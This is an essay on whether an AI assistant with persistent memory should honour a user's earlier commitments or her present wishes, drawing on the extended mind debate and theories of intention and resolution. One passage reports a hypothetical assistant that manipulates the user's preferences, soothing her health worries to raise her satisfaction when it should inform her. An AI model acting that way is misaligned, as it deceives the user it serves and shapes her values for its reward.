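# AI assistants as extended memory and judgment: whether to serve the user's earlier commitments or present wishes

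## The question, and the terms needed to state it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT can keep information about a user from one conversation to the next, for months or years. A user can therefore tell the assistant in advance how to treat a request the user may make later. If the later request conflicts with that instruction, the assistant cannot follow both. Philosophers, economists and doctors were arguing about conflicts between a person's earlier and later wishes long before such assistants existed, and most of the useful arguments come from them.

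*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an example involving an AI assistant. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

Suppose the assistant refuses. Alice goes without the meal or, more likely, gets annoyed and orders it herself through a delivery app. Missing one burger is a small loss, but a piece of software has also taken away her say over her own dinner, a choice that is legal and harms nobody else. If her reason for the rule has gone, perhaps because new blood tests came back clear, the assistant is enforcing a rule she no longer holds. This is called lock-in, which means holding a person to old preferences in a way that blocks legitimate change.

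If the assistant instead orders the food, Alice loses the protection she asked for. Her instruction matters only on evenings when she wants fast food, so following it except when she objects has the same effect as ignoring it. She also learns that she cannot rely on the assistant for this kind of help, and the meal may do her some harm, depending on how ill she is.

Alice also did not say whether or how she could withdraw her rule that the assistant should refuse requests for food. Her second message both withdraws the rule and asks for food. She had foreseen a plain request for a burger, but arguably not an instruction to "disregard what I said".

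Much depends on whether Alice changed her mind between the two messages or is having a lapse, and she could type the same sentence in either case. A change of mind is a real revision of what she values or intends, such as deciding, after some thought, that the diet is not worth the misery. A lapse is a departure from a commitment she still holds, of the sort people make when tempted, tired or ill, and she would probably regret the order by morning.

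### Three candidates

The assistant could serve Alice's earlier commitment, which is an instruction she gave or a resolution she made that she meant to apply later. It could serve her present wish, which is what she asks for or wants when the assistant must act. Or it could serve her considered wish, which is what she would want after calm, informed reflection, whether or not she has ever expressed it.

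The considered wish seems the best of the three to serve, but the assistant has to guess at it, while the other two are on record in Alice's own words. After a change of mind, the considered wish will usually match the present wish, and during a lapse it will usually match the earlier commitment. It can also conflict with both. Perhaps Alice made her rule in a panic after a bad appointment, and on reflection she would want fast food once a fortnight, on a day she picks in advance. She has never said so, and it would be rather insulting to overrule her because of a wrong guess about what she "really" wants.

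In the second half of Carroll and colleagues' story, the present wish becomes harder to trust as well. The assistant's training rewards it for Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than continually encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Alice routinely eats badly and ends up truly satisfied. The Alice who gave the instruction might find this outcome horrifying and call it manipulation. Her later contentment is calm and apparently stable, but it is not a considered wish, because the assistant produced it by reassuring her when it should have informed her. Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's preferences should have authority once an assistant can shape them, and they go on to treat this question formally. The assistant is also not always a neutral party to the disagreement between the earlier Alice and the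 later one, since it may have caused some of the difference between them.

### How an assistant remembers

All this assumes that the assistant still has Alice's instruction when she asks for fast food, which is less certain than it sounds.

The language model inside an assistant does not by itself carry anything over from one conversation to the next. Persistent memory is a store of information about the user that the assistant writes to and reads from across conversations. The system writes notes during or after a conversation and keeps them outside the model. When the user comes back, the system retrieves some of these notes and gives them to the model with the new message, and the model answers using both.

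The writing step has changed quickly. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, wrote a note only on a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and writes notes without any request. The 2026 version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, also revises its notes over time, so that a note about going to Singapore in July becomes, once the trip is over, a note about having gone.

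Users dictate very little of what an assistant remembers. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. In 96% of cases they found no request from the user to remember anything. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.36%, for 7,051 memory updates. The 96% is probably a little high, because Dash and colleagues looked for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and would have missed a user who wrote "from now on, refuse when I ask for this". But their data come from the older kind of saved note, and users presumably dictate even less when a process composes notes in the background.

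The system also chooses what to retrieve from memory. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context seems likely to improve the answer, and it selects what is relevant. Another OpenAI help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT always to keep in mind, because it does not remember every detail of past chats. Users can also write direct guidance in a separate setting called custom instructions. Research systems leave more of these choices to software. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one, Memory-R1, that learns when to add, update, delete or ignore an entry.

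So Alice's instruction can be lost at several points. The system may never write it down, or may write down something milder, such as "Alice is trying to eat healthily". It may fail to retrieve the note when she types "get me the usual from the place on the corner", which doesn't mention food. Or a later revision may delete the instruction as out of date, as it would a note about a holiday that has ended.

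Nobody seems to have directly measured how likely the milder note is. Dash and colleagues did check how well the notes matched what users had said. A language model acting as judge, given each user's full history, rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or fairly paraphrased. But some notes were less accurate. One participant asked for cheap meal suggestions that would give more energy through the day, and ChatGPT recorded that he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". Another asked for bands like Nirvana and got a note saying that the user likes Nirvana. The first request was recorded as a goal and the second as a taste, and Alice's instruction could be recorded as either.

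### Four kinds of stored statement

That would matter, because statements that look alike in an assistant's memory can affect a later request in quite different ways. For example, an assistant might remember four things about Alice: she has high cholesterol (a fact), she likes Thai food (a taste), she wants to eat better (a goal), and she has told the assistant to refuse when she asks for fast food (an instruction meant to bind).

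Now Alice asks for a burger. Her cholesterol is evidence about what would be good for her, and the assistant might mention it. Her liking for Thai food is only a default for when she expresses no view, so ordering a burger doesn't violate it. Her goal counts for more and might justify suggesting a salad, but people often trade one goal off against another, and Alice may do so at dinner. Her instruction is the only one of the four that is about the request itself, and the only one by which she claimed authority over what she would ask for later.

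Many standing instructions involve no such claim. One of OpenAI's examples of a preference that ChatGPT should respect is "don't bring up Stan again". Unlike Alice's instruction, which limits Alice, this one limits the assistant. It doesn't require the assistant to change the subject if the user brings up Stan.

The wording also doesn't always show which kind of statement a user has made. "I'm vegetarian", another of OpenAI's examples, could report a fact about someone's habits, a dislike of meat, or a vow. OpenAI's illustrative test is whether ChatGPT offers vegetarian dishes when a vegetarian user asks for meal ideas. It should do so under any of these readings, but if the same user asks for a steak recipe, the right response depends on which reading is correct.

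The available counts do not show how many people have tried what Alice tried. Dash and colleagues sorted memories by the mental states they recorded. About half of all memories (52%) recorded a mental state. Of those, 73% recorded a desire, which includes preferences, wishes and goals, and 16% recorded an intention, which includes a commitment to do something. Intentions therefore appeared in about one in twelve of all memories, and roughly two thirds of the users with any memories had at least one that recorded an intention. One example of an intention is "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation". Alice might well have said that too, but it is not an instruction to refuse her anything, and the classification has no category for such instructions.

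Engineers have begun to make similar distinctions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on AI systems that carry information forward and act on it, distinguishes a fact, which is evidence for the system to reason over, from a preference, which it treats as a standing instruction to apply. Its "preference" covers both tastes and constraints, so Alice's instruction would be in the same category as her liking for Thai food. The survey finds that current systems rarely mark what kind of item they have stored. Only 72 of the 435 works deal with authority, meaning who or what permits a stored item to influence an action.

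They worry mainly about stored items that gain authority nobody gave them. A preference for fast checkout, built up over many purchases, can quietly become permission to skip the confirmation step. Alice has the opposite problem, because she did give her sentence authority, and the memory store may have kept the sentence without recording that authority.

Ding and colleagues propose, as a remedy, that a record should influence an action only under current, unrevoked authority. This is plainly right for an expired permission. Applied to Alice, it seems to settle the case in favor of her present wish without argument, since "disregard that" looks like a revocation. But the dispute is about whether she can revoke the rule at that moment, while she is hungry and has the menu open.

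### Why the question is practical now

An assistant that can order and pay for Alice's meal can do more to enforce her instruction than one that can only refuse to recommend a restaurant. Agents that can act in this way have spread quickly. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Muse can shop, send emails and plan trips, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails and plan*, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that it "proactively helps people meet their goals". Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts overstates regular use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when a little over 3 million people were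 giving Muse at least one prompt a week.

OpenAI's equivalent, a line of always-on agents called dots, came out later the same month for subscribers on its Pro plan. On 2 December the company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents them as assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and learn what matters to the user. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Plus subscribers in the US can now also complete purchases inside ChatGPT, with their approval. The approval step is a sensible guard against an agent that buys the wrong thing, but it doesn't help Alice, because she would be approving the order when she wants the fast food.

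OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, has a heading that reads "Dots are an extension of you". Philosophers have defended a literal version of that idea, called the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind when they play the right role. The standard example is a forgetful man called Otto and his notebook. If the thesis is true of assistants, then the assistant that refuses Alice her dinner may be part of Alice rather than an outsider.

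## When an outside record or an AI assistant counts as part of a mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) set out the extended mind thesis, which philosophers still debate. They compare two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

In a thought experiment by Clark and Chalmers, Inga recalls that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, because people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them at the time. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, which would mean that part of his belief was on paper.

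Clark and Chalmers count the address in Otto's notebook as one of his beliefs because the entry does for him what a memory does for Inga. The entry and his wish to see the exhibition together explain why he walked where he did. A skeptic could say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as it would be needless to explain Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her own memory.

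Clark and Chalmers also make a claim about thinking, as distinct from believing. In the computer game Tetris, players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the computer does, most people would call the implant's work part of her thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. They generalize this into the parity principle, which holds that a process in the outside world is part of thinking if it would count as part of thinking when it happened in the head. Under this principle, a process can't be ruled out because of its location, but the principle doesn't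 prove that any outside process passes the test.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates these two claims and considers the one about particular beliefs more contentious. The distinction is useful for thinking about AI assistants because they both keep records and draw conclusions from them.

### The conditions on Otto's notebook

A phone book does not become part of everyone who owns one. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case that make it natural to speak of belief:

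- Constant use: Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads as soon as he reads it.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly the word "belief" applies, and some cases in between may have no definite answer. Short interruptions in access don't matter. Otto can't use his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep or has drunk too much, and nobody says that her beliefs vanish each time.

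Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require past endorsement, because people may acquire beliefs they never consciously accepted, for instance through subliminal perception. If Inga can believe something she picked up without noticing, then requiring Otto to have approved each entry sets a higher standard for notebooks than for brains. Without that requirement, though, if someone slips a false address into the notebook and Otto would trust it, he seems to believe it before he has read it. Clark and Chalmers raise the case of a tampered notebook and decline to give a firm answer. In a footnote they consider removing the reference to the past, or keeping it as long as features of the present matter most.

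The case for requiring past endorsement is stronger when the entry is a commitment, because people can come to believe something without deciding to, but they have to make a resolution. If a stranger wrote "I have given up fast food" in Otto's notebook, Otto might read it and skip the burger. He would falsely believe that he had made a resolution, but he wouldn't have one until he adopted it as his own.

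### Objections and replies

Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, collected many of the responses to the paper, and several objections have become standard.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that the thesis rests on a confusion between being connected to a mind and being part of one. They joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. The distinction is real, since Inga can't think without a heartbeat, but her heart is not part of her mind. However, Clark and Chalmers do not rely on connection alone. They claim that Otto's entry functions as a belief, which a pencil does not. The objection has more force against looser claims, such as OpenAI's heading that dots are "an extension of you", which leaves the software's role unspecified.

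Adams and Aizawa also argue that ink on paper means something only because people have agreed that it does, whereas thoughts have meaning without anyone's agreement. Clark replies that people can solve a logic puzzle by picturing overlapping circles, which is surely thinking even though the meaning of the overlap is a convention. This seems right, but it shows only that some parts of thinking can get their meaning from convention.

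Robert Rupert objects that notebooks and memories are different kinds of thing, citing findings from psychology. People remember a word better when they came up with it themselves, and learning a new association often interferes with an old one. Otto's notebook shows neither effect, so Rupert concludes that a science of memory gains little from treating notebooks and memories as the same kind of thing.

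Defenders can accept the differences. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes the view, which Clark developed with Robert Wilson, that inner and outer contributions to thinking are typically very different yet "deeply integrated and complementary."

Otto keeps a notebook because writing lasts longer than his memory does. Rupert may well be right about what psychologists should study, but we can explain Otto's walk just by saying that the entry was there when he needed it and he acted on it. The difference does matter for commitments, though, because a resolution in someone's head tends to weaken or shift as their life changes, while a written one stays the same until somebody edits it. Alice's instruction could outlast her commitment, and the note would then record only what she used to intend.

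Kim Sterelny prefers to say that tools scaffold the mind. People arrange their surroundings to make thinking easier, with signs, libraries and shared calendars, and he regards Otto as an extreme case of this ordinary practice. His position is close to embedded cognition. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, the disagreement is over whether anything in the environment is literally part of the mind.

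Sterelny also points out that other people can reach information stored outside the head and may alter it to deceive, so a sensible person is more guarded about it than about her own memory. Clark and Chalmers answered worries of this sort by noting that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, but the mere possibility does not mean she lacks beliefs. Their reply works for a notebook that stays in Otto's pocket, but less well for a record on a company's servers.

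Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, allows that the mind may extend but denies that the person extends with it. Clark and Chalmers had claimed that Otto himself is a system made up of a human being and a notebook. Harris asks who is the same person as the earlier Otto after Otto starts using the notebook. One candidate is the human being, who still has a poor memory and has to look things up, and another is the hybrid of human being and notebook. Both are psychologically continuous with the earlier Otto, but two different individuals cannot both be identical to him. Plausible theories of personal identity therefore include a rule against branching, under which continuity amounts to identity only when there is a single candidate. Harris argues that the hybrid always breaks this rule because it cannot exist without the human being.

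A defender might say that Otto is whichever candidate continues his earlier life most closely. Harris replies that the hybrid is less like the declining Otto because it suddenly has a far better memory, though he concedes that some version of this defense might work in a few cases. He adds in a footnote that, under the psychological version of the rule, the human being who uses the notebook is not identical to the earlier Otto either. This is a more awkward problem, because it is hard to believe that a man stops existing when he starts using a notebook. The mistake may be counting two candidates at all.

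Critics of the extended mind say that Otto has to perceive his notebook, whereas Inga simply remembers. Clark answers that reading an entry is an internal flow of information for the system of Otto plus notebook. This answer assumes that Otto is that system, so defenders lose it if Harris is right. Clark and Chalmers also have a reply that does not need this assumption. They argue that the robot in the *Terminator* films sees its memories displayed in its visual field, and that these are still memories.

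In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that people should treat AI as part of the self while keeping responsibility for goals and values themselves. By "self" they mean an ongoing process that organizes experience and maintains a sense of continuity. AI could well alter such a process without the software becoming part of any person, so they do not really answer Harris. On his view, Alice's notes could belong to her extended memory without being part of Alice.

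### Testing an assistant against the conditions

Clark expects AI to extend minds. His *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that humans naturally build thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognizing this should change how people see the threats and promises of AI. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), Clark says that outside information counts as part of a person's extended mind if it is "properly integrated" with what the biological core knows. He thinks more personalized AI will get people used to this. Present-day assistants meet some conditions for integration better than others.

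People differ in how constantly they use an outside record. Otto depends on his notebook for nearly everything, while Alice has a healthy memory and knows that she made a rule about fast food. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) consider a similar case, in which Inga remembers the museum's address but uses a notebook anyway. They conclude that having an alternative doesn't matter as long as she relies on the notebook. If she reads the entry and then ignores it, there is no reason to count it as part of her memory. So the case for counting Alice's assistant as part of her memory is fair if she usually leaves food choices to it, but weak if she mostly orders through another app.

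Smart and colleagues mainly ask whether a chatbot's own mind could extend into an outside store. They built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions in the manner of Clark. Software searches 58 of Clark's publications for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, much as an assistant's software retrieves notes about a user.

Their tests show how fragile easy access can be. They divided the publications into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections. When they asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the system that searched paragraphs found a passage that mentioned the cat. The one that searched sections failed to detect that Clark had a cat, although the passage was in its store. These tests date from December 2023, and retrieval has presumably improved, but access can still be fragile. Otto can leaf through his notebook until he finds the page, while whether Alice's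 instruction turns up at dinner time may depend on an engineering choice that she knows nothing about.

Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, mainly because the model doesn't do its own retrieving. Otto looks things up himself, but in Digital Andy a separate app runs the search and the model only receives the results. They disagree among themselves about how much this difference matters, and it wouldn't apply to newer systems in which the model initiates searches.

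From the user's side, this solution makes matters worse. If the assistant searches the notes, reads them and acts on them, they serve as the assistant's memory, and look more like its memory of Alice than Alice's own. This seems to me the most serious difference between her case and Otto's.

 

This problem has a partial solution. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can hold part of someone's mind, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. Their example is a waiter who knows a regular customer's favorite meals, which they suggest might even be a case of extended desire. Smart and colleagues imagine a helper who fetches information for Otto, and think that Otto might keep his beliefs if the helper responded to his requests or anticipated his needs. An assistant that tells Alice "you asked me to refuse this" gives her back the information, so it can guide her as Otto's notebook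 entry guides him, whereas one that silently drops burger restaurants from her search results leaves her without it.

Requiring past endorsement excludes most of what assistants now store. In the ChatGPT histories that Dash and colleagues examined, users had asked for almost none of the notes. Feng and Liu (2025), in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, propose broadening the criterion so that external memory can include beliefs and desires that an AI system reconstructs from personal data, even if the person never chose to record them. They draw on a dataset that includes five years of continuous audio recordings. Such a system might infer a great deal about Alice, and much of it might be true. But an accurate description of her desires is not yet one of her desires, any more than a good biography is part of its subject's memory.

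Alice's instruction meets the condition of past endorsement, which inferred notes fail, because she said it and meant it to be kept. It is less clear that a paraphrase would count. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who is identical from the skin inward but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He believes that the museum is on 51st Street, and walks there. By the same reasoning, if an assistant turns "refuse when I ask for fast food" into "trying to eat healthily", it would put a milder goal into Alice's extended mind. It is more sensible to say that the note has failed to preserve her commitment, because she never endorsed the milder goal.

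Unlike a notebook's maker, an assistant's maker can change how the system writes notes, which ones it retrieves, and how the model interprets them, so the same sentence can lead to a different response after an update. The reply about the surgeon covers tampering that might happen, but updates happen routinely, and the company making them has its own interests. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. That would be a reason to restrict what companies may do to stored commitments, but it does not show that a store under their control is part of anybody's mind.

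### The trouble with automatic endorsement

Otto trusts his notebook without checking it. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that users of language models should check the answers they get, because the models make mistakes and tend to express confidence whether or not they are right. But a user who checks every answer does not meet the condition of automatic endorsement, so the assistant is a source she consults rather than part of her mind.

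People often fail to check. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience reduced the effect without removing it. An experiment described in New Scientist is closer to Alice's case, which involves a record of her own words rather than advice about a difficult image. In 2019, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada let volunteers type out lists of words to help remember them, then secretly added a word. The volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. People can evidently automatically endorse an entry they never made, though Alice might be quicker to notice a false note about her diet, because more is at stake than with a list of words.

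Margondai and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of extension. In constitutive extension, which is Otto's kind, the user automatically endorses the information. For AI, they recommend adaptive extension, which requires users to match their trust to the system's reliability. This is good advice about trust, but it leaves open whether an adaptive extension is part of the user's mind or only a useful resource.

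The original condition concerns what people do, not what they ought to do, so a credulous user may, oddly, have a more extended mind than a careful one. Yet Inga's memory is fallible too. She trusts it by default and checks when something seems wrong. If that is enough for her, the parity principle suggests that it should be enough for Alice. Default trust can be reasonable when an assistant stores Alice's exact words with a date. It is harder to justify when the assistant offers its own conclusion, because Alice has no original to compare it with.

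Commitments add another complication, because a person can endorse the record of a commitment and still resist the commitment itself. When Alice is told that she asked for a refusal, she may accept at once that she did and still want the burger. If Inga did the same with a resolution she kept in her head, people would say that she was breaking it, which implies that she still has it. So Alice's resistance on one hungry evening doesn't show that the commitment has left her mind, or that it was never there.

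### AI extenders

Some philosophers have tried to describe AI tools without relying on Otto's conditions. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines an AI extender as a cognitive extender that uses AI. A cognitive extender is something outside a person, either physical or virtual, that works together with her thinking and improves it. If she loses the extender, she loses the whole benefit and possibly more. Hernández-Orallo and Vold add "possibly more" to allow for atrophy, since someone who relies on a tool for years may be worse off after losing it than if she had never used it.

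Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] when an extender E extends a person A, and A + E when a person and a system work as a team. They say that E's lack of autonomy is crucial to the first case, since otherwise the relationship is a collaboration. For example, a translator uses a program as an extender if she works through the text with it, knows where it tends to fail and corrects what makes no sense. She remains in control and fits its output into her own work. If she instead sends the program a novel and waits for the result, she has outsourced the job.

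By this test, assistants have moved away from extension as they have become more able to act on their own. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's description of the human organism as "the core and currently the most active element" of an extended system. When an agent compares restaurants and prepares the order while Alice watches television, she is not the most active element. But the same product may be an extender for one task and a collaborator for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether the assistant as a whole is part of her mind.

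### Memory and judgment

An AI assistant can store Alice's resolution, and it can also judge whether the resolution applies tonight. The stored resolution is more plausibly part of her mind than the assistant's judgment is.

The content of the resolution comes from Alice, so the assistant's record is correct if it matches what she said. If the assistant keeps her wording and shows it to her when she orders food, it does roughly what Otto's notebook does, and it needs no opinion about her diet to do so.

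If tonight is her birthday, or the fast-food restaurant also sells grilled fish, her words don't settle whether the rule applies. The assistant has to guess why she made the rule and how much she would mind an exception. Its verdict is new content that she has never endorsed, and another model might reach a different verdict from the same note.

The best argument on the other side is the parity principle. If a process in Alice's head worked out whether her rule covered grilled fish, everyone would call it part of her thinking. The Tetris button shows that outside processing can sometimes count as part of a person's thinking, and an assistant's narrow judgments may well count too. If Alice's rule were "no fast food unless I have walked 10,000 steps today", an assistant that counted her steps and applied the rule would be carrying out a procedure she had chosen, much as a calculator does.

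Open-ended judgments are harder to extend because they draw on so much of a person. Otto can use an address recorded in a single line of his notebook. Alice's judgment about tonight should respond to how she feels, what she learned at the doctor's last week and what she has come to care about since she made the rule. These things can affect her own thinking directly, but the assistant has only the information it gets from her or her data. It might still predict her decision accurately, as a close friend might, but predicting the decision is not the same as making it for her.

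Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, reach a compatible view by distinguishing the parts of a cognitive system from the parts of an agent. They imagine Mari, whose psychiatric condition leaves her unable to make free choices in some situations until she wears a device that improves her impulse control, and Reko, whose assistant schedules his tasks, suggests his replies and sometimes advises him to drop a commitment, until he feels that he is no longer in charge. They suggest that Mari's device helps to make her an agent, while Reko's assistant suppresses an existing agent. An assistant that helps Alice act on her own decision resembles Mari's device, and one that takes over the decision resembles Reko's assistant. These thought experiments test intuitions rather than products, but they explain why a tool can be deeply involved in someone's thinking without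 its verdicts being that person's own.

Memory can also go wrong. Another of their characters, Jari, uses a memory aid that begins to show him vivid images of events that never happened, and he starts to reason from them. Memory's stronger claim therefore depends on the record being accurate.

Whether a record counts as part of Alice's mind also depends on how much judgment went into making it. When a system condenses her instruction, that involves a judgment about which part matters. The assistant might even have suggested the rule at her request. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the term "midtended" for cases like this, in which generative AI takes part while a person is still forming an intention. If Alice read the suggestion, thought it over and adopted it, the rule is hers, just as it would be if a doctor had proposed it. If she clicked "accept" without reading it, it is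 much less clear that she resolved anything.

The best candidate for a part of Alice's mind is therefore a rule that she understood and adopted, that is worded in a way she would recognize, and that the assistant reliably reminds her of. Whether the assistant should enforce the rule is a separate question, because people are free to drop even the resolutions they keep in their own heads.

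## Whether being part of the user's mind settles whose wishes to follow

Suppose that Alice's rule about fast food is part of her mind, even though it is stored on a company's server. She now tells the assistant to disregard it and order a burger. People could use the extended mind thesis to argue either that the assistant should follow the rule or that it should order the burger.

The argument for her earlier commitment goes like this:

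1. The stored rule is one of Alice's own intentions.
2. An intention settles what a person will do until she has good reason to reconsider it.
3. Wanting a burger is not a good reason, because Alice made the rule for evenings when she wants one.
4. So the assistant should hold to the rule.

The argument for her present wish starts from the same place:

1. The assistant, or at least the part of it that holds the rule, is part of Alice's mind.
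2. A part of a mind has no standing to refuse the person whose mind it is.
3. Alice is asking for a burger.
4. So the assistant should order it.

Both arguments are reconstructions. Philosophers of action have studied what intentions and resolutions do inside people's heads, and defenders of the extended mind have studied when an outside record counts as a belief. Combining their work is a further step, and applying the result to Alice is an extrapolation.

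### Why intentions resist reconsideration

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future when they could decide everything at the last moment. He answers that deliberation takes time, and that people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities. Intentions can help with this only if they are stable, so people normally don't reconsider them. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which no longer applies once the person's view of the situation changes. Bratman thinks this understates how stable intentions are.

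Suppose you have chosen a play over a piano concert, then find at the theater that the tickets cost more than you expected. If you reconsidered, you might choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time and effort, and you may have arranged the rest of your evening around the play. Bratman judges people's habits of reconsidering by their long-term results, so it can be reasonable to walk in without reconsidering, even if doing so would have changed your mind.

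But Bratman says that someone must reconsider if it is obvious to her that she would do better to, even allowing for the trouble of reconsidering, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment. Alice may well find it obvious at dinner time that she should have the burger. However, she made the rule because she expected to judge badly then, which looks like a special reason.

Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* explains why she might be right to expect this. He defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat contrary desires the person fears she will have. Someone who drops her plan to eat at one restaurant because another now appeals to her is merely fickle, but someone who drops a resolution can be charged with the more serious fault of weakness of will. Holton defines this as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the desires it was meant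 to defeat.

This definition distinguishes between Alice's possible excuses. "I've had a horrible day and I'm starving" is the kind of excuse her rule was meant to withstand. "My blood tests came back clear" gives her grounds to doubt the reason for the rule, and Holton does not count it as weakness to drop a resolution because one now believes its premise is false. He adds that the new belief must not be a rationalization prompted by the desire. An assistant would find that hard to check.

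Temptation can change not only what people want but also what they think is best, which Holton calls judgment shift. Metapsychology's review of his later book on the will, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, describes the research by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller on which he relies. They let children either immediately take a sweet they liked less or wait for one they liked more. When the two were close in value, children who were especially tempted to stop waiting tended to devalue the sweet they had originally preferred. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book, Holton's point is that people who abandon a resolution have often changed their judgment about what would be best. Alice could therefore be sincere when she says that she has thought about it and one burger is fine, and still be having a lapse. The finding may not apply to her, though. Holton notes that when the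 reward for holding out is much larger, thinking about it seems to strengthen people's resolve.

### Where the argument for the earlier commitment runs out

Holton distinguishes rehearsing a resolution, which means reminding yourself of it and perhaps of the reasons for it, from reconsidering it, which means suspending it while you decide again. He compares a resolution to the bolts on a sluice gate. You can inspect the bolts safely, but if you remove them just to feel the force of the water, you may not be able to put them back.

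Holton argues that a resolution gives a person a strong reason not to reconsider in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. If she does reconsider, the resolution becomes one consideration among many and may be outweighed. Holton wants to avoid saying that people can create reasons for an action just by deciding to do it. For example, a young smoker enjoys her morning cigarette but should give up fairly soon. If she has resolved to stop today, it seems reasonable for her to skip this cigarette. If she has resolved to stop next week, it doesn't, though the cigarette would do her the same harm. Holton explains this by saying that her resolution makes it reasonable not to reopen the question.

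By the time Alice types "disregard that", she has probably begun to reconsider her rule. Holton's account therefore supports an assistant that reminds her of the rule before she starts to argue with herself, but gives much weaker support to one that keeps refusing afterward.

A short reminder, such as "you asked me to refuse this", may serve Alice better than a discussion of burgers and cholesterol, which could keep her attention on the food. In Walter Mischel's experiments, which Holton describes, children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. Children who could see the two cookies did far worse at waiting than those who could not, and seeing the single cookie was just as bad. Those who waited longest mostly distracted themselves.

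Bratman's paper also includes a remark about designing artificial planners that seems relevant to assistants. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka that he considers, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you really intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill but do no lasting harm, and you would get the money before it was time to drink. Edward McClennen argues that you should be the kind of person who sticks to the plan and drinks, since only such a person can form the intention and get the money. Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon drinking gains you nothing. But he suggests that someone designing an artificial planner could reasonably build in McClennen's stricter policy if it worked best in the long run.

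Alice's assistant could follow the stricter policy, but the argument from extension can't explain why it should. If the assistant is part of Alice, then she has to justify sticking to the rule, and Bratman's more lenient standard for reflective people applies. If it is a separate machine, a designer may give it the stricter policy, but then it makes no difference whether the rule is in her mind. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani builds on Bratman's work and looks for principles about when an artificial agent ought to undo a commitment, but he considers the agent's own commitments, whereas the commitment here is Alice's.

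### Willpower as a test of the argument for the present wish

Ordinary willpower counts against the initially plausible claim that a part of a mind has no standing to refuse its owner. When Alice walks past a burger restaurant with her phone switched off and keeps her resolution, one part of her mind overrides a desire she has at that moment. Nobody would say that this part had no standing to do so.

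A defender could reply that Alice is refusing herself. But this treats Alice as someone separate from her desires and intentions who gives them orders. Bratman (2017) rejects this picture in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*. On his account, people govern themselves when their actions come from their practical standpoint, which includes their plans and policies and must be reasonably coherent. If he is right, neither the rule nor the craving is Alice, and we should ask which of them speaks for her.

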